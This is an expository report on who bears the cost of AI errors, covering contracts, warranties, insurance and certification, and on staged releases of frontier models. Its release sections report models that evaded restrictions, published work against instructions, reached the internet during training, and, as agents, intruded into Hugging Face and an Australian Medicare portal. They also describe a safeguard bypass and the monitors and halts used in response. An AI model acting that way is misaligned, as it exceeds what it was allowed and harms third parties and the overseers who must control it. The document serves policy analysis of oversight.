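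Small credits can still give a provider a good reason to avoid outages. If an eight-hour outage hit every customer and they all claimed their credits, Microsoft would lose a quarter of its monthly revenue from the service. Claim deadlines and paperwork reduce that loss. But providers have no comparable incentive to avoid wrong answers, except the risk of losing customers who notice them.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

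Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers accept the model's output "as is" and must tell their own users to check factual claims before relying on them. The terms limit Anthropic's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. OpenAI set a similar limit in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, with exceptions such as gross negligence. OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation, but not that their output would be accurate. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary, gives the same 12-month limit.

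This kind of limit would cap the agency's claim for the misread bank statements at £60,000, a third of what the claimants lost. But the agency would probably get nothing, because it had accepted that the output might be wrong.

Individual users get even less. Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found that all six generative AI services they analysed disclaim any guarantee of quality, availability or suitability, whether or not the user pays. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes an Anthropic liability limit of $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Some makers of coding tools also require users to cover the company's legal losses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for whatever its personal agents, called Dots, do on their behalf, including purchases. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare but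 states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack finds that a sample of AI contracts limit the seller's liability about as often as ordinary contracts for online software (88% compared with 81%), but less often warrant that the product will match its documentation (17% compared with 42%). Mack does not give the sample size, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

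Anthropic and OpenAI accept one unpredictable risk. If someone sues a paying business customer because the model's output infringes a copyright or similar right, the provider will defend the customer and pay any damages, with no cap. (OpenAI withdraws this protection if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features, among other exceptions.) Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* reports that the usual defence for not guaranteeing AI output is that it is probabilistic and nobody can guarantee it. But a model can infringe copyright as unpredictably as it can misread a bank statement. Providers probably treat the two risks differently because a court decides whether infringement occurred and what it costs, while whether an answer was wrong, and how much harm it did, depends on how the customer used it.

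The refused claimant has no rights under any of these contracts, and OpenAI's agreement explicitly rules them out. Both companies also bar class actions, so customers harmed by the same fault cannot sue as a group. OpenAI does allow one arbitrator to hear up to 50 similar claims together.

People harmed by an AI system usually have to pursue the organisation that used it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

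### What a promise of correctness would need

A service agreement about correctness would need a definition of an error, a method of sampling decisions, someone to judge disputed cases, and a rule for model updates. The benefits agency and its supplier might define an error as any decision that the benefit rules do not support, given the documents the claimant sent. The supplier would then be responsible for misreading a bank statement, but not for a statement the claimant forgot to include.

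Suppose the supplier promises that no more than 2% of decisions will be wrong, and officers recheck 300 random decisions a month without seeing the system's answers. Even with a system within that limit, more than 2% of a sample will sometimes be wrong by chance, so the two sides agree that the supplier pays only if officers find at least 11 errors. The table shows how often the supplier would pay under this rule, and under one with a sample of 3,000 and a threshold of 74 errors.

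| True error rate | Chance of payment, 300 decisions | Chance of payment, 3,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (as promised) | 4% | 4% |
| 3% | 29% | 96% |
| 5% | 89% | almost 100% |

With 300 checks a month, a supplier that makes 50% more errors than it promised avoids payment in about seven months out of ten. The agency could collect 3,000 checks over ten months, but the supplier might have changed the model several times by then. The contract could require each new version to pass a test on past claims before it replaces the old one. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a much weaker rule. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract.

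Officers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 2% of correct decisions as errors, a perfect system will appear to have a 2% error rate, so the agency cannot enforce a promised error rate much lower than that. The agency also gains at the supplier's expense when its officers record more errors, so someone independent would have to settle disputes.

The cost of checking may explain why such agreements are rare. If each recheck takes 20 minutes, 300 rechecks cost the agency £3,000 a month, or 60% of what it pays for the model. That could be worthwhile for benefit decisions, but not for a chatbot that recommends films.

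Business Law Today (2024) advised buyers to seek warranties of performance and accuracy. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) still listed accuracy warranties, and liability for false statements by AI, among the clauses that the parties dispute. Mark Khater, a Cambridge specialist whom Barry interviewed, recommends that buyers negotiate an accuracy warranty for their particular use and a duty on the provider to disclose known problems. Large financial institutions have the bargaining power to get these terms, but most don't use it, according to Barry.

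### Charging only for results

Some companies avoid part of this problem by charging only when the AI succeeds. In 2023 the customer-service software company Intercom launched the chatbot Fin at $0.99 per resolved conversation. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. A conversation can therefore count as resolved even if the customer gave up in frustration or believed a wrong answer. Intercom's competitor Zendesk has an AI model check whether a conversation was resolved before it charges, but this leaves the judging to the seller's system.

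Charging for results gives the provider a reason to solve more problems, but the provider risks only its fee. If Fin wrongly promises a customer a $100 refund, the shop may lose $100, while Intercom loses at most 99 cents. Having to refund a low price is a weak deterrent, as it was in the laboratory markets.

A performance warranty can put more money at risk. Deep Instinct, a company that uses neural networks to detect malicious software, offered customers up to $3 million in 2021 if ransomware got past its product. It also guaranteed a low rate of false alarms, with backing from the reinsurer Munich Re. Ransomware suits a warranty because it locks the victim's files and demands payment, which makes a failure much easier to notice than a wrong benefit decision.

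### When a warranty identifies a good provider

A warranty can also help buyers who know nothing about the technology. Sanford Grossman set out the economic theory in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Suppose half of providers make errors on 1% of tasks and the other half on 5%, and each error costs the buyer $100. A buyer who cannot tell them apart expects to lose $3 a task, so a warranty that pays $100 for every error is worth $3 a task to her.

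A provider with a 1% error rate pays out $1 a task on average, so it gains $2 by offering the warranty at that price. A provider with a 5% error rate pays out $5 and loses $2. Only the better provider will want to offer the warranty, so the buyer can recognise that provider by the terms it offers. The warranty also gives a provider a reason to improve, because it saves $1 a task for every percentage point it cuts from its error rate.

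This works only if most errors lead to a payment. The table shows each provider's profit per task from the warranty, with the price still at $3.

| Share of errors that lead to payment | Provider with 1% errors | Provider with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.00 | −$2.00 |
| 60% | $2.40 | $0.00 |
| 40% | $2.60 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $2.90 | $2.50 |

Below 60%, both providers make money from the warranty, so offering it no longer shows which is better. Customers may not notice errors, or may give up because the claims process is too demanding. This can easily happen under service agreements that require log files within 30 days.

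The warranty can again be a useful sign of quality if buyers know how rarely it pays out. If buyers know that only 40% of errors lead to payment, they will pay only about $1.20 for the warranty. The worse provider, which pays out $2 a task, would lose money again. A warranty therefore misleads mainly when buyers overestimate their chances of being paid, as people who don't notice errors are likely to do. An agency that publishes the results of random checks would help buyers price the warranty properly.

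### Insurance against AI errors

Insurance can make a warranty credible when the provider might be unable to pay. Munich Re has insured AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began to offer cover for losses from errors by chatbots and other AI tools. The policy pays when the system performs well below the level Armilla measured at the start, for example if its answers fall from 95% correct to 85%, so a single mistake is not enough for a claim. This resembles a service agreement on correctness, but it does not protect against a system that was already poor when the policy began and has not become worse.

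Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, which barely exist for AI, but they can test the system instead. Suppose one system gets 2 of 100 test tasks wrong and another gets 20 of 1,000 wrong. Both have a measured error rate of 2%, but at 95% confidence, the first system's true error rate could be as high as 6.2%, and the second's only about 2.9%. If each error costs $100, an insurer that priced for these upper limits would charge $6.20 a task for the first system and $2.90 for the second. A provider could therefore cut its premium by testing more, even if its measured error rate stayed the same.

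Testing helps much less with faults that affect many customers at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 houses against fire because they rarely all burn in the same year, but one bad update to an AI model may harm all 10,000 companies that use it. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single AI failure.

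Some large insurers have therefore tried to limit what they cover. The same newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from certain policies, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company's ordinary liability insurance may now not cover claims arising from its chatbot.

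Khater expects insurers to change AI contracts faster than regulators will, because insurers will demand that providers share the risk before they cover the providers' customers. They may, but they can also refuse the business, as the exclusions show. Insurance can also make a provider less careful if it covers every loss, so insurers usually leave part of each loss with the policyholder and set safety conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, audits AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance alongside the certificate. An insurer that certifies a bad system has to pay the claims, so it has a better reason to be strict than an auditor who only collects a fee.

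### Independent certification

A small buyer that cannot negotiate a warranty could rely on a certificate instead. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* bases its case for certification on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, and a company that spends more on quality cannot charge more for it. Disclosure alone does not solve this, because documenting a system's weaknesses helps the company's competitors and anyone who might sue it, which gives companies a reason to say little.

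Investors have the same difficulty. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The paper proposes that independent certifiers examine what happens to people once a system is in use, instead of how a model scores on tests before release. The Digital Trust Council published the paper and is promoting this scheme, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

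Certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe's requirements were easy to meet, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

Who chooses and pays the certifier also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported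 more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. This is good evidence that independent audits can improve both the accuracy of reports and the conduct of the companies audited.

An AI certification scheme could copy this design, but AI errors are harder to measure than smoke. A certificate, like a test record, also goes out of date when the supplier updates its model or the agency uses the model for new kinds of claim. The certificate could help the agency choose between suppliers, but it would not replace random checks.

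### Proposals to make developers liable

Legislators can override contracts that put most of the risk on customers. The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm from defective ones. It would also stop developers from using contracts to limit that liability unreasonably. The SAFE AI Act, a newer discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish enough about how the tools work.

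Liability to third parties would protect people whom no service agreement covers, because an injured person would not need a contract with the developer. She would still have to prove that the system was defective and caused her loss, which is difficult when only the developer can inspect it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and forbids contract terms that exclude liability to injured people. Courts may presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This could help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system. It would do little for someone refused benefits, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

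## What graduated releases have shown

AI providers' published contracts leave customers to bear most of the cost of wrong answers. Providers can limit that cost by giving a system few users or few powers at first. In 2026 the makers of the most capable AI models did this several times, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government insisted.

### The parts of a graduated release

Whoever runs a graduated release has to define the stages, what the system must achieve before each step, what to monitor, who decides, and how to reverse a step.

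Stages can differ in who uses the system or in what it may do alone. The benefits agency could add districts while officers still confirm every refusal. It could also stay in one district and let the system refuse claims without an officer's confirmation, which would expose the same claimants to more harm.

Entry conditions work only if the agency fixes them in advance, including how many attempts the supplier gets. Suppose the agency will add districts once officers have rechecked 300 decisions and found no more than six errors, or 2%. A system that gets 3% of decisions wrong has about a 20% chance of passing each test. If the agency repeats the test every month until the system passes, the chance of passing within six months rises to about 74%.

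The size of each step matters too. By the rule of three, a system that has been used n times without failure could still have a failure rate of 3/n. At that rate, a next stage with twice as many uses would average six failures, and one with a thousand times as many would average 3,000, unless somebody noticed the problem early and stopped the release.

The supplier earns more from every new district, and a manager who has promised savings also wants the expansion, so neither should decide whether the system has passed. Returning the work to officers is easy only if the agency has prepared for it. If the system runs on the supplier's computers, the agency can switch it off in an afternoon, but it then needs officers who can process 10,000 claims a month.

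### GPT-2

OpenAI ran the first well-known staged release of a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full model in case people used it for spam or fake news. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it.

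OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the early stages did inform the last one. But two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own full-size copy in August, and after that, withholding the original protected very little. OpenAI also could not reverse any of the steps, because anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it. In the 2026 releases, customers used models on servers the companies controlled, so the companies could monitor use and withdraw access.

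### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model that customers could not buy. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access by early June.

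In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the reason for the restriction. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the software industry needed time to prepare.

Glasswing gave defenders a head start, which is a good reason for a narrow release stage even if nobody learns anything from the stage. It was less useful for testing how people would misuse the model. Companies that want to fix their own software are among the users least likely to attack anyone else's, so their good conduct is weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same model.

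Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was fast for a company that had recently thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had since built new ones. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, but has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem. Its own teams, the US and British governments and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none found a method that worked across a wide range of attacks.

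Anthropic therefore had evidence to support a wider release, but most of it came from deliberate attacks on the safeguards rather than from the restricted stage. The company also decided for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

Anthropic set the classifiers for the new stage cautiously, so that they also blocked many harmless requests. This was sensible because a developer can loosen an overly strict filter later but cannot undo an attack that a weak one allowed. A company executive told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic expected the classifiers to block harmless requests and would improve the safeguards after the launch. Early data suggested that Fable answered without passing anything to an older model in at least 95% of sessions.

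### The suspension and return of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter cited national security without details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a problem.

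Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

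Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. The remedy was also a poor fit for the supposed danger, because a trick that gets around a safeguard works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

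Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but attackers who can keep trying may still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's more important claim is that the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

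The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why the models had to go offline.

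The evidence of a bypass was real, and the response to it changed the product, but politics seems to have played a large part in the decision to suspend access. Anthropic already had a contentious relationship with the administration, and the Pentagon had designated it a security risk. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Described that way, the requirement is too vague to test.

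Anthropic did not object to government gates as such. It wanted a legal process, with clear rules, for blocking unsafe releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a way of scoring bypasses by four criteria:

- how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

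The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on these criteria, at least for the ability it added. A government could adopt a scale like this and announce in advance what score would justify a withdrawal. The companies that would have to obey the rule are also writing its first draft, so someone independent would need to set the thresholds.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and government approval

On 2 June, a week before Fable's launch, President Trump signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced AI models. It set up a voluntary framework for federal officials to examine national security risks for up to 30 days before a public release. Officials were still developing the framework in late June.

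OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through an improvised version of this process. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. The company did not want such restrictions to become the default, because they kept the best tools from developers, companies and people who defend computer networks. OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but it acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools.

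Sol became available to everyone on 9 July, after 13 days. CAISI ran the review, and the commerce secretary, treasury secretary and national cyber director took part. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks.

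The narrow stage therefore affected the public release, and technical evidence played some part. But a customer who started using Sol on 9 July had no published entry conditions to compare with the result, and could not tell what would have made officials refuse. The trial also had the same weakness as Glasswing. Twenty approved customers can find out in two weeks whether a model is useful and roughly how often it goes wrong at ordinary work, but they are unlikely to reveal how hostile users would exploit it. OpenAI then moved directly from those customers to the general public.

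### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest case of a company learning from a narrow release. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the work.

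OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was of low severity, so the company restored limited access. This is strong evidence that the early stage improved the system, because OpenAI found a fault, stopped, added safeguards and tested them. It is weaker evidence about future faults, because OpenAI designed and tested the safeguards on the same kinds of failure, so the replay could not show how they would handle a new kind.

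Even this limited trial had an irreversible effect. The model published a piece of its work on a public website, although it was instructed to share results only within the company. OpenAI withdrew the work quickly, but other developers had already seen the method and went on to use it.

In November OpenAI published a fuller account of its stages, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The table is based on the summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend.

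| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, automatic blocking and monitoring |
| Public release | Wide use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, automatic blocking and later investigation |

Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a large change in risk. At that point the model gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code.

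OpenAI's own people make these decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since begun to rewrite, an internal safety group makes recommendations, senior leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. In November the company also began to bring in outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They will make the reviews more credible if they can publish a disagreement before the model reaches the next stage.

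OpenAI also has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but giving the order is harder. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. Its system now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

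Some gates now apply before a model is finished. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reaches the capability level it calls "Critical". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached that level for cyberattacks. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

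When OpenAI released Astra, it cited a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with the older model, Sol. This is useful evidence because it compares the two models on the same kind of work before outsiders rely on the new one. But total misbehaviour could still rise if people give Astra more than twice as much work as they gave Sol.

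OpenAI would like to go further and require a safety case before it continues any training run of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this requirement an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make the arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Harm before release and late disclosure

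Graduated release is based on the assumption that a system with few users can do little harm. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a serious counterexample, because it happened during an internal test of models with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the experiment. DeBardeleben's *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

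An early stage can be more dangerous than a later one because the model may not have finished its safety training and researchers may switch off protections that customers would have. An experiment can also be very large. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of exposure. A developer would do better to define stages by what the model can reach and what damage it could do there, and to set an entry condition for the first experiment as well as for the first customer. OpenAI's decision to train its frontier models without a live internet connection follows this reasoning.

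The benefits agency faces less risk from its supplier's experiments, but it could make a similar mistake by testing the system on a copy of its real database. A fault that leaked the records would then harm every claimant in the country before the system had been released in the first district.

A gate also depends on people reporting what went wrong. OpenAI's staff began to handle the July intrusion as a security incident on the 5th, four days before the public release of Sol, one of the models involved. Anyone deciding on that launch had good reason to ask what had happened and how far it had spread. OpenAI published a report on the incident on 26 August.

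The delay was longer after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, and the government did not find out until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a minor breach belongs in the record people use to decide whether to extend a system's powers. OpenAI launched Sol publicly after the breach but before the government learned of it.

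OpenAI's disclosure policy now lets any employee propose that the company publish an incident. If people disagree, the internal safety group decides. The company also looks for incidents itself and investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no harm. These are improvements, but OpenAI commits to disclosing its failures only where it judges that disclosure is possible and appropriate. A hospital or government agency that relied on the record would want OpenAI to be required to report incidents within a fixed number of days.

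### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies in California work under such a duty. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and wider deployment, and a second agency controls paid rides. Companies must report collisions to the state within ten days, and a federal order also requires crash reports. Outsiders can therefore see which stage a company has reached and much of what happened during it.

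On 10 August 2023, California allowed Waymo (Google's sister company) and Cruise (owned by General Motors) to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated. This partly reversed the latest stage of Cruise's release, but Cruise kept its permits.

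On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play regulators the whole video, with connection problems in some meetings, but had not told them what it showed. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

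Waymo kept expanding. Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. The company chose the comparison method, but researchers can check its results against the public crash reports.

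This is far better evidence than any AI company has published about its models' errors, but it has gaps. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, which is too few miles to show yet whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. Nearly all those miles were on ordinary streets, because Waymo opened motorway trips to the public only in November 2025. Crash rates also miss some dangerous behaviour. School officials in Austin counted about 20 occasions when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, several after the company had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025.

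Waymo and Cruise received the same permit on the same day, so passengers could not tell from the permit alone which company deserved more trust. The difference became clear through later events and the department's power to punish Cruise for an incomplete account. Hiding an incident from a regulator like this one puts a company's whole business at risk, while an AI provider that delays disclosure usually risks some bad publicity.

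AI providers would find it harder to produce a record like Waymo's, since wrong answers are harder to notice and count than crashes. But they could report some things the same way, such as each breach of containment, along with the model version involved, how long the breach took to stop, and how much work the model was doing at the time.

### Warranted trust, publicity and unequal access

The strongest argument for graduated release is that companies and regulators have sometimes held systems back. Passing a stage is a reason to trust a system more only if bad evidence could have stopped it. California took cars off the road, and OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from staff and paused the training of larger ones. OpenAI then changed the model or its safeguards before proceeding.

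Sceptics suspect that staged releases are partly advertising, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful it is. This can be true even when the restriction is justified. InfoQ (2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, people on Reddit asked whether this was hype and recalled GPT-2. The suspicion was hard to settle because outsiders could not try the model. But the flaws it found were in widely used software, whose makers could check them. Even David Sacks, a presidential adviser who blamed Anthropic's chief executive for alarming Washington, granted that there was "some truth" in the warning.

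The complaint about unequal access is harder to answer. Glasswing began with a small group that included some of the world's largest technology companies, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones did. Anthropic never had to wait, and its scientists used the unrestricted model to speed up protein design about tenfold, according to eWeek. If some firms have access to the best models for only a few weeks longer than others, the inequality may be justified because it helps to repair software that everyone uses. It would be much harder to defend if officials kept choosing the customers, or if small organisations with equally vulnerable systems never got access.

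Being in the first stage can also be a disadvantage. Glasswing's members gained a powerful tool, but claimants in the benefits agency's first district would face an unproved system while everyone else still had an officer. They would not have chosen to take part, and most of the benefit of finding the faults would go to claimants elsewhere. The agency could at least let them ask for an officer from the start and hear their appeals before other claimants'.

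## Surveys and interviews on what makes people trust AI

Providers usually hope that offering appeals or releasing a model gradually will make people trust them more. Most people tell researchers that safeguards would help, but they say this about almost every safeguard they are asked about. Many also already use AI systems that they say they don't trust.

### The safeguards people say they want

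The largest study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne, with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents said how far they agreed that they "would be more willing to trust an AI system" if it had each of eight safeguards. The table counts everyone who agreed at least "somewhat".

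| Safeguard | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train staff to use the system responsibly | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system meets international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
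| An independent third party vouches for the system | 74% |

Seven of the eight safeguards scored within four percentage points of each other, so a benefits agency with money for only one could not use these answers to choose. The most popular safeguards also may not be the most effective. Independent assurance came last, and the job seekers in the hiring experiment put a low value on independent audits too. Yet the trial in Gujarat, where independent auditors got factories to pollute less, is some of the best evidence that any such safeguard improves conduct.

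*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced by the Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents from October and November 2024. Respondents were asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, and could pick any number of answers. The most common answer was laws and regulations (72%), followed by procedures for appealing AI decisions (65%) and information about how a system had reached a decision (61%). Support for laws was up from 62% two years earlier, but the two samples differed, so the researchers treat such changes as only indicative.

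These figures are lower than those from the Melbourne study, in which British respondents averaged between 81% and 84% across the safeguards at about the same time. The format probably explains part of the gap, because agreeing with a statement takes less effort than picking an answer from a list. The wording also differed, since the Melbourne team asked about trust and the British researchers asked about comfort.

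Later polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) argues from the Institute's research that the public will have confidence in AI only if it is safe before companies sell it. That may be true, but people who want a regulator might not become more willing to rely on AI once they have one.

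### Why almost every safeguard wins approval

Survey respondents can favor a safeguard without giving anything up for it, and they can assume that it works. Nobody asked the 84% who liked human override whether they would still want it if decisions took six weeks longer, and they did not know how often the human would correct mistakes.

Australians gave real institutions a similar benefit of the doubt. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), published for a campaign on AI safety, found that only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. After the pollsters gave respondents basic information about what the institute and plan were meant to do, but nothing about their results, most people thought they could be effective.

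Safeguards often work less well in practice than their descriptions suggest. About half of the employees who use AI told Gillespie's team that they had put company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. Such behaviour was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where it had no policy (33%). Part of that difference arises because some of the questions were about breaking rules, and employees without a policy had no rules to break, but customers would still have been wrong to take comfort from a ban.

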